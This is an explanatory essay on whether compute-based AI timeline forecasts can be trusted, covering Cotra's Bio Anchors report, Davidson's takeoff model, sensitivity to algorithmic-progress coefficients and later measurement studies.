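# Can compute-based forecasts of AI timelines be trusted when their key coefficients are unknown?

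## How a compute-based timeline model turns growth rates into a date

A compute-based timeline model forecasts when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most of these forecasters take AGI to mean AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do for a living. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system, compares that with the most developers use now, and calculates how long it will take for growth in computing to close the gap.

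Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report set the pattern for these models and gave a median date around 2050. In 2023, Tom Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that central estimates from compute-based models now fall in the 2030s. It also found that Cotra's and Davidson's work shapes expectations in research, industry and government, and that the models are extremely sensitive to their inputs. A modest change to one of the biological estimates in Cotra's model can move its date by decades.

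### Computation, algorithms and effective compute

Developers train a modern AI system by running huge numbers of examples through it and adjusting its internal settings as they go. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run known as of July 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, some 5,000 times as much.

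Numbers this large are easier to compare in factors of ten, or orders of magnitude. An increase from 10^23 to 10^26 is three orders of magnitude. The base-10 logarithm (log10) gives the number of factors of ten in a number, so log10 of 1,000 is 3, and log10 of 5,000 is about 3.7.

Developers also make algorithmic progress, which means that improvements to algorithms, data quality and training techniques let a model reach the same capabilities with less computation (Epoch AI, *AI software progress*). Forecasters can combine this with hardware growth by using effective compute, which is physical training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since some base year. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives the example of one FLOP spent with 2025 methods being worth ten spent with 2020 methods. A training run of 10^26 FLOP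 in 2025 would then count as 10^27 effective FLOP on the 2020 scale.

The base year matters because the target has to be on the same scale. The claim "AGI needs 10^35 FLOP" is incomplete unless it specifies which year's algorithms the developers would use.

### The formula

With both quantities on one scale, the forecast is a division:

**years to the target = (log10 of effective compute required − log10 of effective compute today) ÷ yearly growth in orders of magnitude**

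The top line is the gap in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, and the bottom line is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the rate is one order of magnitude per year, so a gap of five orders takes five years to close. For any other yearly growth factor, the rate is the base-10 logarithm of that factor.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) looks back at Cotra's forecast and puts the gap from 2020 at about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute. It also gives yearly growth factors based on Epoch AI's data: 3.6 for physical computation and 3.0 for algorithms, which together make 10.7 (the factors are rounded). Dividing twelve by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor gives the wait in years. Without algorithmic progress, effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, the logarithm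 is 0.556, and the wait is about 21.6 years. With algorithmic progress, the factor is 10.7, the logarithm is 1.03, and the wait is about 11.7 years, roughly ten years shorter.

The formula assumes a constant growth rate. If the rate changes, the forecaster divides the distance by the average rate. Davidson gives a simple example that covers a shorter distance, from AI that could readily take over a fifth of mental work to AI that could take over all of it. He estimates this distance at four orders of magnitude. Growth starts at about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and falls to about 0.4 once the largest training run can no longer take a rising share of the world's AI chips. At an average of about 0.5, the transition takes eight years. In his full model, AI also speeds up the research that improves AI, so the average rate depends on how far AI has already advanced.

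### What goes into the speed

Effective compute grows because developers spend more on chips and data centres, each dollar buys more computation as chips improve, training runs last longer, and algorithms improve. The four yearly growth factors multiply, since twice the chips running for twice the time do four times the work. A forecaster can therefore estimate each factor separately and add their logarithms to get the total growth rate.

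Recent figures for physical computation are reasonably consistent. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5 times a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. The product is 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training computation that the same dashboard gives for frontier language models since 2020. Run length is not a separate factor in this calculation because longer runs cost more, so the growth in cost already includes it. A model that starts from spending on the whole stock of chips needs run length as a separate factor. Mixing the two methods would count growth in run length twice or leave it out.

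Fivefold growth is also faster than the 3.6 in Alexander's table, which is based partly on projections of what companies plan to build. Replacing 3.6 with 5, while keeping algorithms at 3.0, cuts the time needed to cover the twelve orders of magnitude from 11.7 years to 10.2.

Not all the terms can keep growing. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense. On the current trend, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Once training time stops growing, fivefold annual growth in compute would slow to about 3.6-fold, unless developers make up the difference with more chips. They may well do so, but a forecaster who extends fivefold growth to 2035 is assuming that they will, perhaps without realizing it.

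### Why the growth term matters so much

At a given growth rate, misjudging the effective compute AGI needs by a given factor shifts the forecast date by a fixed number of years. If effective compute grows 10.7 times a year and AGI needs ten times more than the forecaster thought, it arrives just under a year later than forecast.

The growth rate is in the denominator, so an error in it applies to every year of the forecast. In the table, only the algorithmic factor varies, while the gap stays at twelve orders of magnitude and physical growth at 3.6 times a year.

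| Yearly algorithmic factor | Yearly growth of effective compute | Orders of magnitude a year | Years to cross 12 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 3.6x | 0.56 | 21.6 |
| 1.5 | 5.4x | 0.73 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 7.2x | 0.86 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 10.7x | 1.03 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 18x | 1.26 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 36x | 1.56 | 7.7 |

A small sensitivity analysis, which varies one input and measures how far the result moves, shows that equal errors in the growth rate shift the date by unequal amounts. Suppose the central estimate is 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, and the true rate is 0.3 higher or lower. The higher rate brings the date forward by 2.6 years, and the lower rate pushes it back by 4.8. So even if a forecaster's errors about the rate are symmetric, the resulting range of dates has a long tail on the late side.

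### What one can measure and what one must infer

Outsiders can estimate the physical computation used to train a model from invoices, company accounts, chip sales, and published chip specifications and prices. Developers also sometimes disclose how long a run took. These estimates still require judgement. Epoch AI had estimates of hardware utilisation, the share of a chip's rated speed that a training run actually gets, for only 22 models. It also left AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero out of its long-run trend, because most of their computation went into simulating games and because including them would change the whole fitted line. The remaining uncertainty is modest. Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval for the growth of training computation runs from fourfold to sixfold a year. Combined with threefold yearly algorithmic progress, the lower rate takes 11.1 years to cover the twelve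 orders of magnitude and the higher rate takes 9.6, a difference of a year and a half.

Researchers have to infer algorithmic progress because spending records don't show it. They typically find an older and a newer system that perform equally well and compare the computation each one needed. The estimate depends on which systems and which test they pick.

Prices offer another way to estimate algorithmic progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compiles records of what it has cost to run language models on standard tests, and finds that the price of a given score has fallen by roughly five to ten times a year at the frontier. Market forces and cheaper hardware account for part of that fall, so one must estimate and remove their shares to isolate algorithmic progress, and any error in those estimates carries over into the result. The figure also covers only the cost of running finished models,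 which may not fall at the same rate as the cost of training them.

Another obstacle, according to Sarma and colleagues, is that companies may not publish their best techniques. Davidson, who had to choose a number for his own model, wrote of "massive uncertainty" in the historical data on software improvement. Even perfect historical data would show only the past rate, while the formula needs the rate for the years ahead.

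### Three ways of not knowing

A coefficient is a number that the forecaster must estimate before a model can give a date, such as the factor by which algorithms improve each year. Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the value of a coefficient in a model one accepts as correct. For example, a forecaster may trust the formula but not know whether algorithms improve twofold or threefold a year. In the table, those two values give dates 2.3 years apart.

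Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the model has the right equations and variables. Davidson acknowledges that his framework assumes some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 methods, treats algorithmic progress only as reducing that amount, and does not include data or training environments as inputs. If some necessary skill depends on an undiscovered method that no amount of computation spent on the old methods can replace, then the distance to AGI cannot be measured in orders of magnitude of computation, and a better estimate of the speed of progress would not help predict the date.

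Deep uncertainty means that informed people cannot agree on the model or on the probabilities to put into it. For example, two researchers might accept that algorithms have improved threefold a year so far but disagree about what comes next. One expects this rate to last as long as companies keep adding researchers and chips, while the other thinks the easy gains are used up. If neither has evidence that would change the other's mind, a third person has no agreed probability to use. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

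### From one date to a distribution

Forecasters usually handle parameter uncertainty with Monte Carlo sampling. They specify a range for each coefficient and how likely each part of the range is. A computer draws one value for every coefficient, runs the model, records the date, and repeats this thousands of times. The forecast is the distribution of these dates, so if half of them fall before 2040, the median is 2040.

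In a single run of Davidson's model with his best guess for every input, AI took about five years to go from a fifth of mental work to all of it. The median in his Monte Carlo analysis was about three years, partly because the analysis excluded impossible combinations of inputs. For example, AGI cannot be easy to train and also need many orders of magnitude more training compute than weaker systems, and excluding such cases shortens the typical gap between the two. A tenth of the draws came in under 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. Because the sampling covered uncertainty in the coefficients but not in the model's structure, Davidson then used his judgement to adjust for things the model leaves out, which gave a wider range of 0.3 to 20 years.

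The spread of dates a model produces can be no more reliable than the spread assumed for its inputs. In the earlier example, with a gap of twelve orders of magnitude and physical growth of 3.6 times a year, suppose two forecasters agree that the best single guess for the algorithmic factor is 3. One allows anything from 2 to 4.5, the other anything from 1 to 9, and both spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. Their median dates are the same, a little under twelve years away. But the first forecaster's model gives about a 3 per cent chance that AI reaches the target within ten years, and the second's gives about 33 per cent. The difference comes entirely from how wide a range each forecaster chose. If no one knows the right distribution for that input, it is unclear what either percentage means.

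## Bio Anchors (2020): the cost of a single estimate for algorithmic progress

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, which funds much of the world's AI safety research, circulated *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) for comment in September 2020. She warned that her numbers were still in flux and that she had not settled many of the inputs. She forecast the arrival of transformative AI, which she defined as software that would speed up the growth of the world economy tenfold, from 2 or 3 per cent a year to 20 or 30 per cent, if people used it wherever it was profitable. According to *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022), she estimated a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

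### Six anchors for the computation required

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. Nobody had built one, so she looked for comparisons in biology, which she called anchors.

Three of the anchors start from the computation done by the brain, which Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated at between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. Cotra took a middle value of 10^15 and multiplied it by ten, because she judged that engineers would use computation less efficiently than evolution had. Training a network takes far more computation than running it, so she estimated the training computation using scaling laws, which are measured relations between the size of a network and the training it needs. The result depends heavily on the horizon, meaning how long a system must act before it can tell whether it acted well. This takes a second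 with a slot machine and may take ten years with a new company. Cotra allowed for horizons of minutes, hours and years, and each step up multiplies the training computation by a thousand or more.

Another anchor uses the computation a child's brain performs while growing up. A human childhood lasts about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP per second the total is about 10^24 FLOP, only ten times what it took to train GPT-3. Cotra set her own median for this anchor much higher, at 10^28 FLOP. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied 10^16 seconds of animal life by 10^20 animals alive at any moment and 10^5 FLOP per second for each animal, which makes 10^41 FLOP. The 10^5 figure treats every animal as a nematode worm, on the grounds that other animals add a negligible amount to the total. The sixth anchor treats the human genome as a network with about 750 million parameters and a long horizon.

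| Anchor | Weight | Median FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Time for better algorithms to halve it | Most that algorithms could ever save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Network, short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 10% | 3×10^33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Network, medium horizon | 30% | 3×10^34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Network, long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
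| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The weights add up to 90 per cent. Cotra kept the last tenth for the possibility that all six anchors were far too low.

The medians of Cotra's anchors for the compute requirement alone cover thirteen orders of magnitude, and she put a wide distribution around each. Combined, the distributions span more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to Barnett (2022) in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. In a review summarised in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, the economist David Roodman pointed out that the anchors contradict one another. He wrote that by mixing them, Cotra expressed "radical uncertainty" about which framework was right as well as about the numbers inside each. She was therefore very open about how little she knew about the requirement.

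### Where the halving time came from

For each anchor, Cotra used a single halving time for algorithmic progress, with no uncertainty range. The halving time is how long better algorithms take to cut the necessary computation in half. Her values ran from 2 to 3.5 years, which means algorithms improving by 22 to 41 per cent a year.

Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They measured how much computation later designs needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. To match it, a design had to include the right label among its top five guesses 79.1 per cent of the time. For each design, they multiplied the computation per image by the number of images in one pass through the data, and then by the number of passes it took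 to reach that accuracy. Six models, including AlexNet, held the record for efficiency at some point. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less computation than AlexNet, and EfficientNet, in 2019, needed 44 times less. Over those seven years, the computation needed halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by 68 per cent a year.

The measurement depended on small choices about training. AlexNet had reached 99.6 per cent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain. A small change in how they scheduled the training of the newer models often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. They had only a few data points on a few tasks and said they did not know how far the rate would apply to other tasks.

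Hernandez and Brown also found much faster progress outside image recognition. In machine translation, the transformer, introduced in 2017, matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less computation, which means the computation needed halved every six months. (GPT-3 and its successors are transformers.) Progress was faster still in Go and the video game Dota, though each of those rates came from a single research group over a short period. They thought the 44-fold figure probably understated progress in image classification, because it measures progress only from AlexNet onward and so leaves out whatever computation AlexNet itself saved compared with scaling up earlier methods.

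Cotra instead lengthened the 16-month figure to between 2 and 3.5 years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on improving an ImageNet score but not on transformative AI, since no one had trained such a system. Any saving would have to come indirectly, from methods developed for other tasks, and might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She told readers that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust the figure and that some would reasonably shorten it.

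Cotra knew of one other systematic study, Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware in fields such as chess and Go. She chose not to examine it in detail because most of it predated deep learning. She relied on a summary by the researcher Paul Christiano, who read its results as halving times of 13 to 36 months.

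Cotra said that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent the least time on it of the model's four main components. In the forum discussion of the draft, she agreed with a reader that the model should have included uncertainty about algorithmic progress, with a fairly wide range, and that this was among the most important things to work on next.

### What critics said at the time

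Several critics objected to the use of single estimates. Barnett noted that the model used one each for the price of computing, the growth of spending and the pace of algorithmic progress. The published distribution therefore included uncertainty about how much compute AI would require, but not about how quickly that requirement would be met. He thought that including this uncertainty made the range so wide that the report should barely change anyone's views. Before 2020 he had believed AI was somewhere between 10 and 100 years away, and he still did.

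Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, defended the model on more modest grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He valued it for the limits it set on plausible dates. One was that developers could probably afford even the high estimates of the compute required before 2100. Barnett objected that this too rested on a single guess. Cotra assumed the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years for five decades, but over the previous decade halving had taken more like 3 to 4 years.

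Barnett expected his corrections to push the forecast date later, and he suggested similar caution about algorithmic progress. A commenter interpreted his point better, replying that added uncertainty makes both very early and very late dates more likely, so Barnett's argument should also raise the probability of AI by 2030.

Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, set the model's halving time for algorithms at 1.3 to 1.6 years, close to what Hernandez and Brown had measured, and got a median of 2036. Faster algorithms account for only part of the shift from Cotra's forecast. He also assumed a model that runs on about thirty times less computation than Cotra's and changed the weights on the anchors, while his assumption of slower hardware progress made the date slightly later. He also objected that the halving times were static and would ideally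 be distributions that change over time. Algorithmic progress turned out to be faster than even his aggressive scenario, in which efficiency doubled every 1 to 1.3 years.

The blogger nostalgebraist thought the model's forecast depended mostly on one assumption, that the price of computing would keep falling for decades. If it falls far enough, even a rerun of evolution becomes affordable, and the choice of anchor hardly matters. A change of seven orders of magnitude in how far prices could eventually fall moved the chance of transformative AI by 2100 from 34 to 78 per cent. A defender replied that this is an enormous change to any input, and that it barely affected the forecast for the next ten or twenty years. The defender was more convincing on hardware prices. But nostalgebraist had also said, in passing, that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that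 readers should trust the dates less for that reason.

### Whether a coefficient can stand for a new paradigm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that forecasters can learn nothing about a machine's use of computation from the brain's. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but no one concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts. He also denied that new methods simply do what old ones did with less computation. Cotra's halving times imply that algorithms became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If so, a programmer with the methods of 2006 and 50 times the computation should have been able to match the best systems of 2021, which Yudkowsky thought plainly false. He argued that AGI would be built with methods nobody yet knew, which a coefficient fitted to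 earlier methods could not describe.

*Biological Anchors* collects the replies. Karnofsky answered the comparison with watts by saying that he would also take a power-based forecast seriously if AI had kept improving as its power use rose, and had begun to do what insects do at about an insect's power. Mark Xu proposed that each algorithm benefits from more computation within a certain range, above which the returns fall steeply, and that much of the benefit of new algorithms comes from extending that range. On this view, the growth of computing still determines how fast AI progresses, provided that researchers find a suitable method soon after they have enough computing power to run it.

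According to Christiano, a team using modern algorithms could have won the 1995 world computer chess championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used. Over twenty years, that means the computation needed halved every three and a half years, the slowest rate in Cotra's table. But he added that the old program basically could not reach the playing strength of 2015 on any amount of hardware. The same two decades of chess programming therefore yield a modest coefficient or an almost unlimited one, depending on the level of play chosen. Christiano considered the first comparison more relevant to judging how fast AI will take off, but the second matters more for Yudkowsky's purpose, since AGI lies beyond anything existing systems can do.

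One reader of Cotra's draft defended the framework more broadly, arguing that it assumes almost nothing. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can raise the requirement and enter whatever trend they expect in data collection. That is true, but it partly supports Yudkowsky's position, because anyone who sets a coefficient that can cover any kind of progress must already have a view about that progress.

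### Expected and actual growth

By 2026, forecasters had five years of data to check the inputs against. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on work by John Crox, who compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumed growth rates with Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025 and companies' plans for the next few years.

| Yearly growth | Expected | Actual and planned |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | about 2.8x | 3.6x |
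| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

(The 2.8 is what remains when one divides the expected total by the algorithmic factor. That 3.6 appears twice is a coincidence.)

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall. The rest comes from physical computation, mostly because training runs grew longer, which neither forecaster had allowed for.

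Most of the error in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came from taking AlexNet as a guide to the frontier, rather than from her own adjustment to the AlexNet figure. Had she used the unadjusted 16-month halving time, she would have entered growth of 1.68x a year, which closes a little under a third of the gap between 1.3x and 3.0x. Alexander attributes the larger error to task difficulty, since researchers have already found most of the savings on an easy task but many remain on a hard one.

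Her forecast for physical computation looks very good by comparison. She expected someone to spend $1 billion on a training run in 2025. At the prices she assumed, that would have bought about 4×10^26 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released that year. Her spending forecast was bold at the time. In the LessWrong thread *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), one participant recalled that superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, had predicted in 2022 that the largest run of 2024 would cost $35 million.

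Cotra's model put the chance of transformative AI by around 2030, which Alexander takes to be the current median forecast, at less than 10 per cent. Measurements have shown that the model's growth rates were wrong, but they have not yet shown that its date was, since 2052 is still 26 years off. Alexander is comparing her forecast with other people's, which are mostly for AGI, while hers was for an economic transformation that might come later. Participants in the 2025 thread disagreed about whose dates had held up worse, and one of them expected the shortest current forecasts to fail as well.

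### How much of the miss one coefficient explains

Alexander concludes that correcting only the estimate for algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's date very close to today's forecasts. Davidson's model gave 2030 when Crox ran it with Epoch AI's numbers, but its equations differ from Cotra's. A rough calculation with Cotra's own inputs tests Alexander's conclusion more directly.

Take the anchor with the most weight, the medium-horizon network, which needs 3×10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods. In 2020 a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP, and Cotra had the price halving every 2.5 years. She had spending on the largest run reach a billion dollars in 2025 and double every two years after that. Affordable computation then grows by 0.27 orders of magnitude a year from 2025 on. If algorithms add r orders of magnitude a year, the number of years from 2020 until someone can afford the training run is

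**t = 9.23 ÷ (0.27 + r)**

where 9.23 is the gap in orders of magnitude, once one allows for the faster rise in spending before 2025.

This formula leaves out the ceilings in the last column of Cotra's table. For the medium-horizon anchor she assumed that algorithms could save a factor of 1,000 at most. The next table gives the date with and without that limit. (It ignores her cap on spending, at 1 per cent of GDP, which would delay the latest dates by a year or two.)

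| Halving time for algorithms | Yearly factor | Affordable in, without the ceiling | Affordable in, with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years (Cotra's slowest) | 1.2x | 2046 | 2046 |
| 2 years (Cotra's value for this anchor) | 1.4x | 2042 | 2043 |
| 16 months (ImageNet) | 1.7x | 2039 | 2043 |
| 7.6 months (Epoch AI's 3.0x) | 3.0x | 2032 | 2043 |
| 6 months (translation) | 4.0x | 2031 | 2043 |

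Without the ceiling, Alexander is right. Replacing one number moves the date from 2042 to 2032, and also correcting physical computation would bring it forward by only about another year. With the ceiling, every halving time of two years or less gives 2043, because algorithms have reached their full thousandfold saving by then. If progress slowed gradually near the limit, a faster rate would still bring the date forward by a few years, though by much less than a decade. At threefold a year, algorithms would reach the limit in a little over six years, so little or none of the saving would be left by now.

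Cotra used a single number for how fast algorithms would improve and another for how far they could improve. Critics hardly discussed the second number, the ceiling. The ceiling may also explain why the halving time could seem unimportant. In Alexander's summary of Yudkowsky's essay, which is a dialogue, the character representing Open Philanthropy objects that the model isn't very sensitive to algorithmic progress. When Alexander entered a halving time of 1.5 years in 2022, along with slower hardware progress, lower spending and different weights on the anchors, the median moved later, to about 2065. A sensitivity analysis that varied only the speed and kept the ceiling fixed would not have revealed the problem.

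Cotra's low estimate of the growth rate also made the anchors, on which she had spent most of her time, look more important than they were. At her rates for this anchor, each order of magnitude in the requirement adds about 2.4 years to the forecast, compared with about one year at a growth rate of 10.7x a year.

A critic on LessWrong, replying to Alexander within days, disputed that a single number had spoiled a sound method. He argued that rough estimates work when each input is off by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel, but fail when an input has no connection with what it is supposed to measure. He considered a sum over all the nematodes in history to be such an input. Alexander had pointed out that the extreme anchors cancel, leaving a sensible one in the middle. The critic objected that the middle estimate came from the same reasoning as the nematode figure.

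His other example is harder to dismiss. From 2024, developers found that models do much better when they spend more computation working through an answer, and this gain does not appear in training compute. The critic estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Part of recent progress has therefore come through a variable that Cotra's model lacks, the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned of. Alexander thinks the deviation is probably too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. Another reader added that long deliberation soon costs more than hiring a person. On present evidence, the missing variable is a real structural gap in the model, but a smaller error than the one in the coefficient.

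A commenter on Alexander's retrospective suggested that social pressure may have more or less fixed a respectable date in advance, without anyone meaning to deceive. If so, had Cotra started with a better estimate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted some other input until the date sounded reasonable again. Cotra's median was 32 years away, and Yudkowsky had hinted at the same problem in 2021 by citing Platt's law, the joke that every forecast puts AI thirty years away.

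Alexander replied that he had considered this and come to believe it less. He argued that Cotra had little freedom to choose another number, because Hernandez and Brown had written the only study of its kind for modern machine learning, and that even their figure without her adjustment would have given too late a date. The table supports his second point, since the unadjusted figure gives 2039. His first point is less convincing, because Hernandez and Brown also reported a halving time of six months for translation. Cotra could have used that rate for an optimistic case, and she also chose the ceilings.

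The commenter's best evidence was Cotra's 2022 update, in which she moved her median to 2040. She listed about five changes to her assumptions, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, and said they came more from further thought and conversation than from events. The model evidently had many inputs that a reasonable person could change. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, recalled replacing each number in her spreadsheet with the one he believed and getting a median of around 2030. A critic objected that if the method could yield 2030 as easily as 2050, its results must reflect the user's intuition. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he granted that they still played a central part.

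Cotra's algorithmic figures made the forecast date later, while her assumption of a billion-dollar training run and her optimistic hardware prices made it earlier. This mixture counts against the idea that she was aiming for a late date. She could also have produced it by unconsciously aiming for a respectable middle date, and nothing in the published record rules that out. If she simply had a bad number, a better measurement of algorithmic progress would have fixed the forecast. If she was also adjusting towards a date, the measurement would have helped only if she had committed to it, and to the ceilings, before seeing the resulting date.

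## What measurements of algorithmic progress can and cannot establish

Cotra had one systematic study of modern machine learning to work from. Researchers have since measured algorithmic progress in language models, and their central estimates range from about 1.6x to about 60x a year. Part of this spread comes from small samples. The rest comes from differences in what the studies measure, which more data would not resolve.

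### Adding a date to a scaling law

The usual method starts from a scaling law that gives a language model's loss, which is a measure of how badly it predicts the next word of a text. In the most common version,

**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

where L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable settings in the model (its parameters) and D is the amount of training text. Researchers estimate the other letters from data. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a bigger model or more text means more computation and a lower loss.

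Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, added the release date to this formula. They assumed that better algorithms act as if the model and its training text grew by a fixed percentage every year, even when N and D stay the same. A developer can then lower the loss in two ways, by scaling up or by waiting for better methods. To find the coefficient, one holds the loss fixed and asks how much less scale is enough after a year's wait. On a logarithmic scale, the answer is a ratio:

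**yearly saving = effect of one year on the loss ÷ effect of scale on the loss**

The researchers calculate this separately for parameters and for text, and the two savings add up to the saving in computation. The denominator matters as much as the numerator, because if researchers underestimate how much scale helps, they overestimate how fast algorithms improve.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted the formula to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their scores on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the computation needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.4. When they pooled the ten versions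 that predicted best, the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, or a factor of 1.6 to 256 a year. Much of the uncertainty is therefore structural, because it concerns which formula is right, although a forecaster would see it as an error bar on one coefficient.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient. The researchers cautioned that they had not observed a gain of even 10,000 times in their data. Early developers never trained models large enough for such a comparison, so the figure relies on an estimate of how much compute 2014 methods would have needed to train one.

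The estimate, usually rounded to threefold a year, is still widely used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes its figure for algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies threefold algorithmic progress by 1.5 for hardware and 2.5 for investment to get 11.25, which it rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. It also cites a newer estimate of sixfold algorithmic progress, which would make the product 22.5.

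### How much computation helps

The sixfold estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, often become too easy within a year or two, so the researchers combined 38 of them into a single scale of capability for 179 models. They then assumed that

**C = k × ln F + b**

where C is capability, F is training computation in FLOP, k is how much capability a given proportional increase in computation buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

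k is hard to estimate because developers have scaled up computation and improved their algorithms at the same time, so a line through successive frontier models mixes the two effects. The researchers therefore looked within families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Only three families had enough data, all versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each. The average k was 0.168. With that value, b had risen by 0.297 a year at the frontier, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

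A lower k raises the estimate of algorithmic progress in two ways. It makes Δb larger, because b is whatever computation does not explain, and the formula then divides Δb by k. The estimate is a fourfold improvement a year with k at 0.20, from LLaMA 2, and about twentyfold with k at 0.12, from LLaMA 3.1. Including statistical error, the yearly improvement factor ranges from 1 to 50 across the three families. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 value but had no strong reason to leave it out.

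Other methods applied to the same collection of models gave a wide range of estimates. Estimating k from all the models together gave between 2.7 and 3.5 times a year, but this method counts some of the benefit of better algorithms as a benefit of computation. A simple regression on computation and date gave 20. Direct comparisons between models of similar capability gave values from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10.

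### Laboratories choose the size of their runs

The formula that includes the date treats all laboratories as having equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some laboratories have better algorithms than others, and that each one decides how much to scale up knowing how good its own are. This can bias the estimate of algorithmic progress in either direction.

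If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, perhaps because both depend on good engineers, a researcher who sees only the data will credit it with some of the algorithms' effect. The fit then overstates the effect of scale and understates algorithmic progress. The opposite error occurs if a laboratory with better algorithms can beat its rivals using less data, and so stops scaling up sooner. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) describes a case that fits this second pattern. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to advanced chips, used 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for its largest LLaMA 3.1 model.

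Whitfill simulated the bias using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. He set true progress at 45 per cent a year and varied the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size, with 1,000 simulated datasets for each value. The standard method gave an estimate of 16.5 per cent a year at a correlation of +0.5 and 93 per cent at −0.5. The exact figures depend on his assumption about how much laboratories differ.

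He also found a hint that the 2024 study overstated the growth rate. Experiments that keep the algorithms fixed put β, the exponent for training text, at around 0.37, whereas the study estimated it at around 0.04. Since β is in the denominator of the growth rate, the overstatement is, on a first reading, about ninefold. The growth rate is the logarithm of the yearly factor, so dividing it by nine would turn threefold yearly progress into 1.13-fold. In the earlier example, with a gap of twelve orders of magnitude and physical computation growing 3.6-fold a year, the wait would rise from 11.6 years to 19.7.

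Whitfill stresses that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 study attributed the difference to the scale of the models in its data. Still, Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

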